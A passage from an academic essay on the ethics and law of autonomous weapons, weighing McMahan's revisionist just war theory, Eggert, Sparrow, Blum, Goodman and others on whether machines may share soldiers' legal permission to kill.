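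Benbaji and Statman's tests would give a less certain answer. A state with no such machines could reasonably refuse terms that let its rivals use them, because it could predict which side the terms would favour. That objection would weaken if every state could afford the machines. On their theory, the answer would also depend on what states actually accepted, and whether a machine can have duties would matter much less.

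### Respect as a matter of convention

Sparrow's objection to these weapons does not depend on soldiers having given anything up. He follows Thomas Nagel, who argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that whatever we do to a person intentionally, even in war, we must direct at him as a subject. An attacker must therefore relate to his enemy as one person to another. If a robot decides whom to kill, nobody relates to the victim in that way.

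But Sparrow admits that the robot may be only the officer's means of killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away does not know whom she will kill, and few people think that this alone makes the attack disrespectful. He therefore appeals to convention. What counts as humane treatment of a prisoner depends partly on what people at the time consider humane. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. In Sparrow's view, the duty to respect an enemy is deep and stable, while convention helps to settle which acts violate it. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill, and takes this as evidence that using them expresses disrespect. He also points out that people came to regard chemical weapons as evil in themselves only after a long argument.

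Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow has misread Nagel, who is concerned with why the victim is attacked. On their reading, the enemy respects a soldier by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as joining an army, and a machine that can tell soldiers from civilians could target him for the same reason. Skerker and colleagues also want to examine the polling before treating it as decisive. They believe their own account better explains why sending a machine is disrespectful. On that account, the officer who sends it refuses to treat his enemies as equals in a reciprocal relationship.

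Sparrow's version also covers simple weapons, which is an advantage. Using the munition over the depot could express contempt even if the munition was too simple to count as doing the targeting. The weakness of this version, as Simpson and Müller noticed, is that conventions change. Respect for the dead is a very old custom, and many soldiers have risked their lives to recover bodies. Hostility to armed robots is recent, and most of the people who feel it have never had to choose between facing a robot and facing a frightened man with a rifle.

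### What the public and soldiers believe

Claims about what people accept can be tested. In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether a representative sample of 750 American adults believed in moral equality. They gave each person one of five invented news stories about two countries, Eastland and Westria. In one story, Eastland invades without provocation, seizes Westria's two largest oil fields and kills 500 soldiers in an assault on a base. In another, Eastland makes an identical assault during a counterattack, after Westria has invaded. People who believed in moral equality would judge Eastland's soldiers the same way in both stories.

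*In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that 62.8 per cent of respondents thought the soldiers had acted ethically in the counterattack, against 22 per cent in the invasion. For taking part in the invasion without committing a war crime, 56.9 per cent favoured prison for the soldiers and 40.6 per cent favoured execution. When the story described the invaders as unwilling conscripts, support for execution fell to 21.8 per cent. The respondents distinguished reluctant soldiers from willing ones, much as revisionists do, although McMahan opposes punishing either.

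In two further stories, Eastland's soldiers captured the base and executed unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. When Eastland was the aggressor, 73.1 per cent of respondents favoured prison for the soldiers, but when it had a just cause, about half were willing to let the massacre go unpunished. Sagan and Valentino conclude that writing revisionist principles into the laws of war would reinforce dangerous intuitions that encourage the killing of civilians.

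McMahan (2019) disputes this in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, arguing that the findings do not support the fear that revisionism would make war more barbarous. He notes that the answers cluster at the extremes, and that few respondents seem to have considered what their views would allow an enemy to do to captured Americans. No revisionist thinks a just cause excuses a massacre. Still, the findings fit his prediction that soldiers with a just cause would abuse any special permission.

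About 150 people read each story, so the separate percentages are rough, but a gap of forty points is far too large to be chance. However, *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), another reply, raises doubts about the survey's validity and how far its results generalise. The stories made it obvious who was in the right, which is seldom obvious in real wars. Asking whether soldiers "acted ethically" is also different from asking whether both sides should have the same rights. People might support equality more if they were asked about reciprocity, such as how each side should treat its prisoners.

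Soldiers may think differently from civilians. Skerker and colleagues report that US service personnel "overwhelmingly accept" moral equality with conventional enemies. This is the impression of the one among them who has worked with the US military, formed over a long acquaintance, and they give no figures. The philosopher Nancy Sherman found in interviews that many American veterans worried about whether their wars were just. These reports are compatible because a soldier can doubt his own cause and still think that the enemy soldiers shooting at him do no wrong.

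These findings weaken Skerker and colleagues' suggestion that the widespread aversion to killer robots comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand soldiering. They suggest that anyone who believes in moral equality will feel this aversion, whether or not the belief is true. (One of the three does not find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.) This may explain soldiers' feelings, but it explains the American public's poorly if most Americans do not believe in moral equality.

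Benbaji and Statman also have some reason to worry, because more than half of the respondents who read about the invasion wanted to imprison soldiers for doing what the law allows. The public could disapprove of invading soldiers and still accept the law that permits them to fight, since accepting a rule in Hart's sense does not require thinking it morally right. But the respondents who wanted imprisonment either did not know the rule or did not regard it as binding.

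### What a revisionist can use

Public agreement does not prove revisionism right either, and McMahan's case against the agreement view does not depend on it. McMahan denies that a Polish volunteer in 1939 consents to be killed when he puts on a uniform, since he wears it to draw fire away from civilians. If the uniform did signify consent, McMahan argues, a patriot who refused on principle to consent to any Nazi evil would have to fight without one. The law would then condemn his only honourable course by treating him as an unlawful combatant. McMahan concludes from the oddity of this result that the uniform does not signify consent.

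Even if soldiers really consented to the rules, their consent would not be enough to justify killing them. McMahan imagines a villain in nineteenth-century Europe who has already wronged a man, falsely accuses him and challenges him to a duel. The man accepts from a sense of honour, holds his fire and is killed. His consent may mean that the killing is not murder, but it does not justify it. Lazar also objects to moral equality because of civilian deaths, which no agreement between soldiers could justify.

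Skerker and colleagues could answer that they do not rely on consent, and that they exclude states like Nazi Germany. The harder case is a basically just state that starts an unjust war. They think people should keep supporting a good institution through an occasional bad project, as taxpayers should keep funding schools after a year with a dubious curriculum. But a soldier defending his home is not in the taxpayer's position. A tourist must submit to a foreign police force when it arrests him by due process, but he surely has no duty to help the same force rob him. If the defender has no duty to let the invaders attack him, he has not given up his claim against them, and their officer never had the permission that they say he may not pass to a machine.

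For a revisionist, then, an invader wrongs the defender by killing him, whether with a rifle or a machine, and the agreement adds nothing to the wrong. A soldier on the unjust side who is liable to attack lost his right through his own conduct, not by agreement. McMahan allows that a person who has lost a right against some harm may keep a right not to suffer it at the hands of certain people, so a revisionist could try to argue that such a soldier is liable only to attack by humans. But McMahan's reason for liability, that harm should fall on the responsible and not on the innocent, applies equally whether a person or a machine delivers the harm. If a police officer could stop a murderer only with a device that fired when the murderer raised his gun, the murderer would have little ground to complain that no person had fired it.

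Mavrodes's idea is more useful to a revisionist because his convention only removes permissions. McMahan already accepts one such rule, the immunity of all civilians. States could adopt a similar convention against letting machines select people as targets. Once it was in force and preventing wrongful deaths, a just combatant would have reason to follow it even where a particular machine would have killed only people who were liable to be killed. This is close to what Sparrow wants, but it is based on the lives the convention would save, not on what the weapons express.

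States have not yet made such a convention, and the existing one about uniforms does not obviously exclude machines. A weapon that recognised uniforms more reliably than a tired infantryman does would serve the Polish volunteer's purpose better, though he would have good reason to object if it mistook farmers for soldiers or kept firing at men who had surrendered.

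## The view that the law's permission to kill was made for humans only

Skerker and colleagues say that an officer cannot give a machine his permission to kill, because a machine cannot bear duties. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, starts with the more basic question of why soldiers are given such a generous permission. She thinks the reasons concern human beings and do not cover machines.

Like the revisionists, Eggert thinks the law permits killing enemy soldiers who have done nothing to lose their rights. She also shares Lazar's objection that no harm to civilians is proportionate to an unjust goal. She therefore finds it morally absurd that Russian soldiers in Ukraine can act within their legal rights when they kill civilians they were not aiming at.

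Eggert still thinks the law should give both sides the same permission, partly because soldiers know so little about their cause and their targets. She also points out that some soldiers fight under duress and others believe a lie, like the Russians who thought they were going to free Ukrainians from "fascist monsters". These soldiers do wrong when they kill Ukrainian defenders, but they may not be to blame, and she thinks it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.

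A machine is neither innocent nor culpable, and it does not feel fear or pressure that would make doing the right thing hard. Eggert therefore sees no reason for the law to make the same allowance for machines. She wants governments to ask whether a machine could spare people who have a right not to be harmed, which is a different question from whether it could follow the law.

Eggert's objection applies even to a machine that never misidentifies anyone, and it does not assume that being killed by an algorithm is an insult to human dignity. The munition over the depot might recognise the conscript's uniform correctly. If he is defending his country, she would still object that he has a right to live, and that the difficulties that lead the law to tolerate such killings by humans do not apply to the machine.

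Eggert draws two conclusions. The first is that obeying the law does not make a killing permissible. Revisionists already believe this about soldiers, so it corrects Arkin's standard but is not an objection to machines in particular. The second is that the law should not give machines the permission to kill that it gives soldiers. This does distinguish machines from soldiers, but only if the reasons for the permission really are about human beings. Some may not be, since a government's doubts about its cause do not depend on which weapons it uses. The unfairness of forbidding self-defence seems to be the reason most specific to humans, though Eggert discusses it only briefly.

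### A weapon with no life to defend

Suppose the scout leaves the depot and meets a sentry, who raises his rifle. The scout belongs to the invading army and believes what his government told him about the war. On McMahan's account, the scout has no more right to fire than the murderer who faces a police officer. But a law requiring him to let himself be killed would demand more than most people can manage, and he may not be at fault for being there. If the invaders had sent a robot instead, the sentry's shot would only have destroyed a robot.

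Nathan Wood emphasizes this difference in an early paper, *The Problem with Killer Robots*. He grants that losing an expensive machine matters morally, because the money could have helped someone, but he doubts that the loss outweighs a human life. The patience Arkin expects of robots for the sake of civilians could also benefit enemy soldiers. A robot could tell the sentry to drop his rifle, let him shoot at it, and move close enough to disarm him.

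Self-defence does not fully explain the soldier's permission to kill, however. The sleeping conscript threatens nobody, so the scout who shoots him is not defending himself in any ordinary sense. *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (Blum, 2010) describes how Bosnian Serb forces shelled Bosnian soldiers playing football in front of about 200 civilians in a Sarajevo neighbourhood in 1993. An international tribunal convicted Bosnian Serb commanders of harming the civilians but found nothing unlawful in attacking the players.

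One could stretch the idea of self-defence to cover part of this permission. If the scout lets the conscript sleep, the conscript may be awake when they next meet, and a soldier who had to judge how dangerous each enemy was before firing would sometimes be killed while doing so. On this view, the law gives soldiers wide latitude to kill in order to protect their own lives. A robot on its own does not need that latitude either.

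### Whether soldiers must capture when they safely can

Lawyers disagree about whether even a human soldier may kill an enemy whom he could safely capture. Blum, a Harvard law professor, accepts that the present law allows this, but she proposes two changes. First, soldiers could still presume that enemy combatants are dangerous, unless there was evidence that a particular person posed little or no threat. Second, attackers would have to capture or disable people instead of killing them where feasible. Under the first rule, threat would depend on a person's role, the moment and the place. The conscript does a job that civilians often do, is asleep, and is thirty kilometres from the front.

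The legal scholar Ryan Goodman thinks the law already contains a narrower rule similar to Blum's second. *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman 2013) argues that Additional Protocol I forbids manifestly unnecessary killing, based on Article 35, which bans superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, and the hors de combat rule in Article 41. In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the back of the head, though the soldiers could easily seize him. In another, a platoon with time to spare finds a fighter at the bottom of a well, with a handgun but no provisions or rope, and drops three grenades on him. In a reply to critics on Lawfare, Goodman calls his principle the "lesser evil" rule and says it applies, for example, when capture would be equally effective and would not endanger the attacker's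 forces.

The critics he was answering, four law professors, argue in *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) that the purpose of force in war is to defeat the enemy as a body, so a soldier is a lawful target simply because he belongs to it. The Protocol limits incidental harm to civilians but has no similar rule for combatants, and they infer that states did not want one. They accept that commanders often prefer capture, but as a matter of policy, not law. They warn that a legal duty to capture would make soldiers hesitate, and that some would die as a result.

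According to Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), one writer Goodman cites, Meyrowitz, was discussing weapons that make a wounded man's death inevitable after the battle, not the choice to kill instead of capture. Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, also denies that there is a duty to capture. But he thinks that a fighter whom the enemy has effectively captured is already hors de combat, which would probably protect the man in the shower.

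The critics seem closer to existing law. Goodman concedes that no treaty states his rule outright and that state practice arguably does not support it. There is much less disagreement about how soldiers should behave. Goodman reports that when the ICRC consulted experts on a similar rule, none claimed that a commander ought to kill unarmed enemies he could clearly capture without undue risk.

Much of the practical dispute concerns danger to the attacker, which using a machine can reduce. The ICRC's 2009 guidance says that an army can hardly be required to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy. Israel's High Court went a little further in a 2006 ruling on civilians who join in the fighting, holding that soldiers need not attempt an arrest that is too dangerous but must always consider one. Infantry can seldom capture an armed man without risk, so Goodman's rule would rarely bind them.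 A robot working far from its own side's troops could often satisfy his condition, and its delay in firing would endanger none of them.

Goodman also suggests that the law could require more of those who plan an operation than of a soldier with a second to decide. The people who write a machine's targeting rules are planners, and they may have months to decide.

Corn and colleagues' point about defeating the enemy as a body does not depend on the attacker being in danger, so it is no weaker when the attacker is a machine. Killing the conscript weakens his army whether a soldier or a machine does it. But capturing him weakens it too, and the St Petersburg Declaration, which Corn and colleagues quote in support of their view, states that it is enough to disable as many men as possible.

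### Why the machine should be lethal at all

Wood wrote his early paper as a doctoral student, some years before he defended the use of imperfect drones. In it he grants Arkin's hopes for robots and the claim that they will aim better than soldiers, then asks why they would need to kill. Armies usually win by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, alive or dead. An accurate robot could therefore aim at the legs. If a state regards insurgents as criminals, Wood thinks its robots should try to arrest them, as the police would. He quotes John Canning's description of a "dream machine" that takes an enemy's rifle, saws it in half and gives him back the pieces.

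Wood argues that if killing is unnecessary, a robot built to kill is immoral and probably illegal. He agrees that the treaties do not require soldiers to shoot to wound. But they prohibit weapons that make death inevitable when disabling the enemy would be enough, and he thinks this prohibition would cover a robot with lethal targeting rules. The Opinio Juris objection to Goodman does not undermine this argument, because it concerns weapons, not soldiers' choices.

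Aiming is less clearly part of a weapon's design. Rifles are lawful although armies train people to aim them at the chest, and software that aims at the chest might seem only to automate that training. Wood also mentions a medical test that the ICRC proposed in 1997, under which a weapon would cause superfluous injury if it killed more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent of those who reached hospital. A very accurate robot that aimed to kill would probably fail this test, but the test was only a proposal.

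Wood admits that he has no direct answer if lethal machines turn out to be more effective, since the principle of necessity would then not exclude them. But Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon is lawful, and he thinks they would have to prove the advantage first. When only lethal force would work, the robot could ask a person for permission. This might be too slow in air combat, so Wood would let the person give permission as soon as danger appears, or even give blanket permission to use whatever force the machine judges appropriate. Allowing this concedes much of his argument, because a commander who could give blanket permission on the first morning of a battle would often do so, and the robots would then be as lethal as any others.

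The proposal also fits some machines much better than others. An explosive munition cannot aim at a man's knee to avoid killing him. Wood replies that small drones with light firearms might do the same work more cheaply, since a Hellfire missile costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents at most. But an army that already has explosive munitions will want to use them. Even in Wood's later *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the example drone that clears a command centre kills every soldier inside. The standard in his earlier paper would require him to ask first why the drone could not wound them instead.

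### The commander behind the machine

Eggert raises an objection to her own argument. An autonomous weapon is only a weapon, and the commander who launches it may honestly but mistakenly believe that their cause is just. If the law rightly makes allowances for soldiers who make this mistake, it is hard to see why their choice of weapon should matter.

Eggert replies that a good reason for letting humans kill some innocent people is not necessarily a good reason for letting machines do so. That is true, but her reply does not explain what the difference is. She adds that a fuller theory would first establish when killing by a machine is just, and then what people may do with such machines. Robillard would reject that order, because he thinks machines do no killing apart from what people do with them.

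She could make a better reply, which is that the scout cannot help knowing little about the man in his sights, whereas a commander who sends a munition that detects only uniforms has chosen to know little when she could have sent one that gathers more information about its targets. The ICRC holds that a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make while it is active. A commander who can do this at a desk has less excuse for not knowing whom she will kill. But she may still be sincerely mistaken about the war itself, and choosing a better weapon would not correct that.

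Eggert also assumes that a machine should meet a moral standard at least as strict as the one for people. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (2025) rejects a similar general idea, that we ought to program autonomous systems to do whatever a human should do in the same circumstances. It argues that we may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person, partly because we can know in advance how the machine will behave. Such foreknowledge is limited in war, where the user of an autonomous weapon usually does not know who will trigger a strike. Even so, the argument means that Eggert has to show why the standard for machines should be stricter.

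### Soldiers who need the machine's protection

A machine has no life to defend, but people may use it to defend their own. Suppose the munition is circling above a platoon of thirty soldiers trapped in a wood, and enemy soldiers are about to fire on the platoon. If fairness lets the platoon shoot back, it would be strange to forbid them to use the munition for the same purpose.

Eggert could accept this exception. A machine would then be permitted to kill only when the people it protects are in danger. Umbrello and Wood similarly let a drone attack an isolated company only while the drone is covering troops on the ground.

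It is hard to limit who counts as a threat in war, though. The shells in the conscript's depot may reach the platoon next week, and more people die with every extra week of fighting. Blum replies to the most extreme version of this reasoning that if future danger were enough to justify killing, children would be targets, because some of them will later join the army. For threats that are neither immediate nor a generation away, she relies on a standard of reasonableness. She also admits that threat becomes harder to define when an army uses drones or robots, because it is unclear whom the enemy is threatening.

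### Drone pilots are not in danger either

The law's permission to kill does not depend on the attacker being in danger. Attackers were killing from safety long before autonomous weapons, and the law gives a drone pilot on another continent the same permission as an infantryman under fire. *Out of the loop*, an article on the legality of autonomous weapons, points out that the law of armed conflict has never been about ensuring a "fair fight".

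Blum is willing to restrict the pilot too. She argues that armies with better technology can find out more about their targets, and that what they can do may determine what they ought to do. People already expect rich armies to use precise bombs near civilians. She recognises that holding these armies to a higher standard could discourage them from buying precise weapons, and that a side would have to abandon or change her rules if they made it much harder to fight effectively. Eggert also suggests that precision weapons, which make it easier to target individuals, may call for a more individualised law generally.

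This is consistent, but the argument from self-defence then separates attackers in danger from attackers who are safe, rather than people from machines. It puts the drone pilot among the safe attackers, along with the loitering munition.

Eggert can still say that the pilot may be tired, deceived or afraid of disobeying, and that the machine has no such excuse. But an excuse only reduces the killer's blame. If the pilot and the machine would kill the same innocent man, the pilot's excuse does not help the victim. Eggert's argument is stronger if the law is lenient because soldiers' abilities are limited. The law can then reasonably demand more of any attacker who can do more, and a machine that can wait and look again should have to do so, whether or not a pilot is steering it.

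### Eggert's alternatives

Eggert considers four ways to regulate autonomous weapons if the world does not ban them. The first is two bodies of law, under which soldiers would keep the present rules while machines could harm only people who were overwhelmingly likely to be morally liable. She calls different laws for different weapons almost impossible in practice, because someone would have to define autonomy, distinguish its degrees and determine each person's liability. Liability also depends on which side is just. An invader who believes in his cause would regard most of the defenders as liable, and so would his engineers. A rule requiring machines to disable or capture people whenever possible would avoid this difficulty, since both sides could follow it without agreeing on which side is just.

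Eggert's second suggestion, which she arguably prefers, is to give human rights law a larger role in war. It protects individuals better than the law of armed conflict, and it would also cover police forces that used autonomous weapons. She acknowledges that the relationship between the two bodies of law is fiercely contested and that a framework built on individual rights may not be feasible yet. Human rights law might also lead to more than a stricter standard for these weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that they violate human dignity because they make life-and-death decisions without being able to understand the value of a life, an objection that better targeting would not remove.

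Until such a framework is feasible, Eggert would consider forbidding machines to target people and allowing them to target only physical property. This resembles the ICRC's treaty proposal and is close to how armed forces already use most of these weapons. This rule requires no judgment about anyone's liability, but it does not protect everyone near the target. An attack on a warship can kill its crew, and a munition that could lawfully strike the depot might still kill the conscript asleep outside it.

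Her remaining option is to let machines use only non-lethal force, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind. Armed forces already have such devices. Blum notes that a stunned soldier may return to the fight when the effects wear off, so an army would often need people nearby to take him prisoner, which would put them in danger again.

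## Which reasons for following the law still hold when a machine does the killing

As Eggert argues, a machine doesn't need the law's allowances for fear and self-defence. But McMahan's reasons for accepting laws that differ from deep morality mostly concern what people at war can't find out and the institutions they lack. An army that sends loitering munitions instead of scouts may overcome some of these difficulties, but others will remain.

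The concession is that the law should give both sides the same rules and that those rules should let soldiers kill enemy soldiers. McMahan defends these two parts with different arguments in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* (2007). A neutral law could instead forbid both sides to do anything an unjust army ought not to do. McMahan rejects such a law because it would restrain nobody and would deny defenders the right to defend themselves. When machines replace soldiers, the reasons for giving both sides the same rules hold up better than the reasons for permitting the killing of enemy soldiers.

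| Reason for keeping the law as it is | Does it depend on who or what fires? | What a machine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the cause | No | People decide earlier, with more time and advice |
| Ignorance of the individual | Partly | Sensors and records may reveal more about a target |
| Abuse by the unjust side | No | A few planners can do what took many soldiers |
| No court to rule on the war | No | Fewer people would have to obey a ruling |
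| Need for a simple rule | Partly | Software can apply long rules, but enemy soldiers must still understand them |
| War is a fight between groups | No | Nothing, as long as the targets are people |

### Ignorance of the cause

Suppose that one manufacturer sells the same munition to both armies, changing only the uniform described in the target profile. Each version finds a man asleep beside a supply depot. The two images might be almost identical, although one man is helping to defend his country and the other is helping to invade it. A better camera would not help, because nothing at the depot shows whose cause is just. That depends on what the two governments did and demanded before the war, and on whether the one that attacked had any alternative.

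Better sensors therefore do not reduce the ignorance that McMahan considers most important, which is about whether the war is just. Better reasoning might, since a language model can compare the public evidence about how a war began, and its assessment could well be sounder than that of a nineteen-year-old soldier who has heard only his own government's account. But no defence ministry would buy a weapon that did not launch whenever its software judged the war unjust. Tests of military AI may also omit the question of whether a war is just. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets, covers the law on the conduct of war. It assesses moral as well as legal risk, and takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from American military doctrine. But it excludes the law on when states may use force, so a model could do well on it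 while choosing targets for an aggressor.

Machines do change who has to judge the cause, and when. The officials who approve the target profile, perhaps months ahead, and the officer who launches the munition from a desk now take the scout's place. McMahan notes that at present only people with decision-making authority are liable for an unjust war, and that the law presumes they have "competent legal counsel". An officer planning an autonomous strike may not rank that high, but she shares some of their advantages, since she is in little danger, has time, and can ask for advice. In *Laws of War*, McMahan rejects the idea that soldiers know too little to answer for their part in an unjust war. He thinks that people often have to decide hard moral questions and answer for their mistakes, above all when deciding whether to kill. This view is harsh on the scout, but much less so on the officer.

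Her excuse is therefore weaker, but time and advice do not correct the error itself. McMahan traces soldiers' trust in their cause partly to in-group bias, the tendency to believe one's own side and distrust outsiders, and people in offices have it too. Military lawyers can tell her whether a target is lawful, but they work for the same government as she does. A law that forbade only the unjust side to launch such weapons would not stop her, just as it would not stop the scout, because she would think it was meant for the enemy. Eggert accepts uncertainty about the cause as a reason for a neutral law, and that reason seems to apply equally when a government sends robots.

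McMahan opposes punishing soldiers for fighting in an unjust war partly because nobody could give a whole army fair trials. Autonomous weapons might weaken that objection. If a few hundred officers launched most of the weapons, a court could try them all, though the victors would still be the judges.

### Ignorance of the individual

Machines could help most here. A munition could circle the depot for hours, and its operators could combine the images with intercepted calls or captured draft lists to work out what the conscript does and whether he serves willingly. Infantry can seldom learn this much about the people they shoot.

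The value of this knowledge depends on which side has it. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions of thought about when killing in war is permissible. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, looks at the killer's intentions. The other, which includes the revisionists, asks whether the target has become liable to be killed through his responsibility for a threat. Leveringhaus points out that on this second view a killing may be permissible even if nobody can be held responsible for it, so the absence of a human killer would not by itself make it wrong to kill a liable man. By the same reasoning, no improvement in the killer can make it right to kill a man who is not liable.

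An army with a just cause can therefore use better information to spare people. It could leave the reluctant storeman asleep and go after the officer who planned the invasion. An army without a just cause has almost nobody it may kill, so the only good use of the information would be to hold its fire. It might well use the information to choose targets instead. If its software ranked the defenders by how willingly they fought, it would first attack the people who had rushed to enlist when the invasion began.

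### Abuse, courts and simple rules

McMahan expects unjust armies to use any permission that the law gives to just ones. The owners of autonomous munitions would still be tempted to abuse such a rule, and software would let them do so on a larger scale. If the law allowed just combatants to attack civilians who bore heavy responsibility for an unjust war, soldiers would have to abuse the exception one at a time, and some would hesitate. With autonomous weapons, officials could write a broad reading of the exception into a target profile once and copy it to ten thousand munitions.

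McMahan compares the flat ban on attacking civilians to a law that forbids everyone from owning a gun. Such a law sometimes leaves an innocent person without the best means of defence, but if the state can enforce it, every innocent person is safer than if some citizens could keep guns. The comparison does not depend on whether a person or a machine does the shooting.

His argument against a neutral ban on killing enemy soldiers is weaker against a ban that covers only killing by machine. He says a neutral ban would take away the defenders' right to defend themselves. Under a machine-only ban, defenders could still fight with human soldiers, so they would lose that right only if they could not hold out without the machines. A small country running out of infantry might be in that position.

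Machines do not provide the court that McMahan wants, either. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend its military operations there. Dill and Shue had expected a ruling to take several years, but this was a provisional order in a case about the Genocide Convention, and Russia ignored it. McMahan foresees problems even with a court that could rule during a war. The judges might be partial, states might press for the punishment of whole armies, and soldiers would need to know what to do when the court contradicted their country's law or their own judgment. A munition has no judgment for the court to contradict and no fear of its government, but it is no more likely to comply with a ruling, because it runs on the settings of whoever launches it.

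Rules still need to be simple when a machine does the killing, mainly because the people they protect have to understand them. Dill and Shue doubt that combatants could follow rules tied to each person's moral status. A computer can apply a rule with a thousand conditions almost as easily as one with three, provided that someone can find out whether the conditions hold. But a soldier who wants to live has to know that he should drop his rifle and raise his hands, and a farmer has to know that he is safe if he keeps out of the fighting. If a munition killed or spared them according to a weighted score, they could not tell how to stay alive, and a court could hardly tell afterwards whether the score had been reasonable.

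### War between groups

Dill and Shue's main objection to liability-based rules is that war is a fight between groups, and this holds whether a person or a machine does the shooting. *Limiting the Killing in War* calls the large-scale violation of individual rights a noncontingent feature of combat. A conscript paralysed by a fragment from an autonomous munition deserves his injury no more than one paralysed by a scout's bullet. The objection would stop applying only if machines replaced the human targets as well.

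Some collectivists go further than Dill and Shue and argue that soldiers are merely instruments of the state, so only the state or its leaders answer for the war. McMahan thinks it absurd to blame all the wrongful killing by German soldiers in the Second World War on an abstract state, or on a handful of leaders most of whom "only gave orders and never killed a single person". If an army used only machines, its fighters really would be mere instruments, and the people involved would only have given orders, built something or pressed a button. If these people don't wrong the defenders who die, nobody does, which is very hard to believe. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore concentrates responsibility for an unjust war instead of removing it.

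### Removing the obstacles in the wrong order

According to McMahan's 2007 essay, respect for individual rights requires people to try to overcome current obstacles to knowledge and gaps in institutions. As people overcome these, he writes, the reasons for following some of Walzer's central principles "will diminish and, perhaps, disappear". This argument gives makers of autonomous weapons only limited support. Good sensors remove some obstacles to knowledge about individuals, but the obstacles that matter most to McMahan concern whether the war's cause is just.

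It matters a good deal whether states set up a trusted court before they have accurate weapons. If they did, soldiers on the unjust side would have a reason to stop fighting, and accurate weapons could then help the just side confine the harm to people who are liable. If the weapons come first, both sides will have them, and an army that sincerely but wrongly believes its cause is just will become better at finding people it has no right to kill.

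McMahan also hopes that individuals will come to think differently. People who take the moral equality of combatants to be a basic moral truth believe that they wrong nobody by obeying a call to fight, even in a war they think unjust. If they saw it as a convention that permits some grave wrongs, they could no longer "defer with complacency to a command to fight", and governments might start fewer unjust wars for fear of mass refusal. (He concedes that seeing civilian immunity as a convention too would probably do harm.) An officer who launches a munition can be complacent in the same way. She can tell herself that the weapon checked every uniform and spared everyone who surrendered, but a weapon that did both may still have killed only innocent people.

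### A hundred defenders and a hundred invaders

A hypothetical machine never misreads a uniform and kills every enemy soldier it meets. To keep the question of liability separate, we assume that nobody tries to surrender, nobody is already wounded, and none of the soldiers is committing a war crime when the machine arrives.

An invading army launches the machine first, against 100 soldiers who are defending their country from an unjust attack. All 100 killings are lawful, but on the revisionist view they are wrongful because the defenders have done nothing to lose their right to life.

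The defenders then acquire an identical machine, put the invaders' uniform in its target profile and launch it against 100 invaders. Sixty are volunteers who are responsible for their part in the invasion, and 40 are conscripts whose government threatened their families. All 100 killings are again lawful. Barry and Christie hold that coercion removes the liability of soldiers who are not culpable. If so, 60 of the dead were liable and 40 were not. The killings wrong those 40 even if the defenders can justify them as the lesser evil.

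On McMahan's stricter view, coercion reduces a conscript's responsibility but seldom removes it, so all 100 invaders may be liable to be killed. There may then be no wrongful killings, but only if killing the conscripts is necessary and proportionate to their smaller share of responsibility. McMahan has suggested that coalition troops in the 1991 Gulf War may have had to accept greater danger to spare Iraqi conscripts, though not to spare the elite Republican Guard. Defenders who use a machine risk only the machine, so they would have less excuse for killing all 40 conscripts than a platoon would.

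The same level of accuracy thus produces 100 wrongful killings for the unjust side and between none and 40 for the just side. For the just side, status is a proxy for liability, and its reliability depends on who is in the opposing army. If 95 of the invaders had been responsible volunteers, at most five killings would have been wrongful. Status gives the unjust side no evidence of liability, however accurately the machine identifies it.

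Good but imperfect infantry in the machine's place might overlook five of the 100 enemy soldiers and kill two passing farmers whom they mistake for soldiers. If they were fighting for an invader, they would wrongfully kill 95 defenders and two farmers, or 97 people in all, while the machine would wrongfully kill 100. The machine overlooks no soldiers and kills no farmers, but it kills three more innocent people. That is not necessarily a worse result, because Haque thinks killing a civilian is worse than killing an equally innocent soldier. On these numbers, the machine does less wrong only if killing a farmer is more than two and a half times as bad as killing a defender.

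The result is different for the defenders. If their infantry overlooked three volunteers and two conscripts, they would kill 57 volunteers, 38 conscripts and the two farmers. If the conscripts are not liable to be killed, 40 of those killings are wrongful, the same number as the machine's. But the machine would kill no civilians and would stop three more of the people responsible for the invasion. A revisionist can therefore welcome better recognition of uniforms when the defenders have it and regret much of its effect when the invaders do.

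If the machine could distinguish coerced conscripts from volunteers, the defenders could avoid all 40 of their wrongful killings, but this would leave 40 armed men in the field. The invaders could avoid their 100 wrongful killings only by not launching the machine.

### The law as the best guide available

Neither commander in the example can tell whether her side is the just one. The invading officer probably believes that it is, and will take the arithmetic as a reason to use the weapon. This gives people who regard the law as the best available guide a strong argument. Under a rule that only the just side may use a weapon, each side will think it has permission, whereas both sides can act on a rule about surrender or red crosses.

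Dill and Shue could accept most of the counting, since they do not claim that killings within the rules are morally justified. They defend their framework by arguing that it protects life to some extent, makes no false claims about the morality of what individuals do in combat, and serves morally important functions of law, such as giving usable guidance. They also deny that all soldiers who fight for an unjust cause, whether or not they know it is unjust, are justified or even excused. On their account, the 100 dead defenders are a reason to condemn the invasion, not to change the weapon's target profile.

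Heller expects machines to eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. If he is right, the two farmers survive whichever side sends the machine, without a court first having to decide whose war is just. McMahan, who supports the neutral ban on attacking civilians, has no reason to reject this gain.

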